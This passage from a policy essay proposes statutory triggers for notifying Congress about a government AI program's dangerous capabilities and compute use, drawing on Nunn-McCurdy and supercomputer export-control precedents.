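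Weapons programs once avoided notice in much the same way. They reset their cost baselines shortly before reaching the 15% limit, so in the defense act for fiscal year 2006 Congress added a limit of 30% over the original baseline, the Department of Defense explains. The AI clause can copy this by adding to (a)(4):

> or at 1.75 times the reference rate in force when this section became law;

Even with the Secretary's change in force, the certifier's estimate would reach that level on July 1, 2028, two months before the pace doubled. The original trigger would have fired earlier, but the executive can't postpone the July date by choosing a new baseline.

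#### A sincere disagreement

On September 6, 2027, a program's head of testing writes to its director that a new model has a 40% chance of being able to attack a power grid. She bases this on two weeks of informal use. The certifier's scheduled test found nothing, but it covered a narrower set of skills. The director reads her evidence carefully and puts the chance at 1%.

No trigger fires. Trigger (5) depends on the director's finding, and the director honestly finds less than a 5% chance. The wording about ordinary care doesn't change this, because the program has crossed no trigger that an official could know about. On September 30 the director signs a truthful statement that the program has crossed no trigger.

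The drafter should replace (a)(5) with:

> (5) any official named in the annex finds at least a 5% chance that a model has a capability listed there. That official shall send the finding directly to the committees, and the director may add comments but may not delay it.

Each named official should also separately sign the regular statement in (e). The head of testing's estimate would then reach the committees by September 13, followed by the director's estimate of 1% and the reasons for it. The certifier could design a broader test and report the result a few weeks later. If the director turns out to be right, legislators will have read a short notice and a test result they didn't need.

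### Would anyone read the notices?

One objection to having so many triggers is that the committees would stop reading the notices. The amended compute trigger would produce the most notices. The 25,000-chip cluster could complete more than 300 training runs a year of 10²⁴ operations each, and any run that used a borrowed model could require notice. The clause should therefore require one compute notice for each family of models and have the program list later runs in its regular statement.

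The other triggers would probably produce far fewer notices. With quarterly reviews, the invented error rates above imply fewer than two false alarms a year. The Nunn-McCurdy Act's any-one rule has not overwhelmed Congress with notices. The Congressional Research Service counts 24 breaches in the ten years from 2012, or 2.4 a year across all the weapons programs covered. At the nuclear agency, the problem was missing notices. Construction budgets change more slowly than AI models, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that legislators should worry at least as much about missing notices as about receiving too many.

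The committees can also treat some notices as more serious than others. Bommasani and colleagues suggest requiring more supporting documentation for more serious incidents. Similarly, the statute could require the full briefing only when a model crosses two triggers within 90 days or when the certifier fails to rebut a dangerous-capability result. The committees would still receive short notices when a model crosses only one trigger.

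### Keeping the numbers current

Fixed numerical thresholds go stale, sometimes very quickly. In the defense act for fiscal year 1998, Congress required companies to notify the government before exporting powerful computers to certain countries. According to the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*, William Reinsch, who was in charge of export controls at the Commerce Department, predicted that rapid improvements in computers would soon make the provision's "absurdity" obvious.

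Reinsch was largely right about the number. In August 1999 the Federal Register (1999) announced an increase from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). By March 2001 the threshold was 85,000. The law survived these changes because it let the President set a new level after sending Congress a report justifying it. At first the President had to wait 180 days for a change to take effect, which Reinsch considered too long. The version in the U.S. Code sets the wait at 60 days.

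GAO's *Computer Export Controls* found that the President's July 1999 report did not fully meet the statute's requirements. Under an AI statute, a change should not take effect until the committees have received everything the law requires, including the certifier's opinion.

For AI, there is also pressure to lower compute thresholds. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1.3 in 60 days and 2.4 in 180 days. A rule that allows only increases, like the FRONTIER Act's, would therefore make the threshold more outdated every year. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new compute definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. That would stop the executive branch from quietly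 weakening the threshold, but it would also delay a reduction even if everyone agreed it was necessary.

A notice statute can treat the two directions differently, because lowering a compute threshold gives legislators more information and raising it gives them less. Paragraph (f) could become:

> (f) *Revision.* The certifier shall review every number and test at least every 180 days. It may make a trigger easier to cross, or add a test, as soon as it informs the committees. The Secretary may make a trigger harder to cross, or retire a test, no sooner than 60 days after sending the committees the change, the reasons and the certifier's written opinion.

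The new wording covers tests as well as numbers because a saturated test needs replacing, and changing its passing score won't help. A government could still let the clause go stale by denying the certifier the staff to carry out its reviews. To guard against that, a default rule would automatically divide the compute thresholds by 2.4 if the certifier missed a review. The main threshold would fall from 10²⁵ operations to about 4 × 10²⁴.
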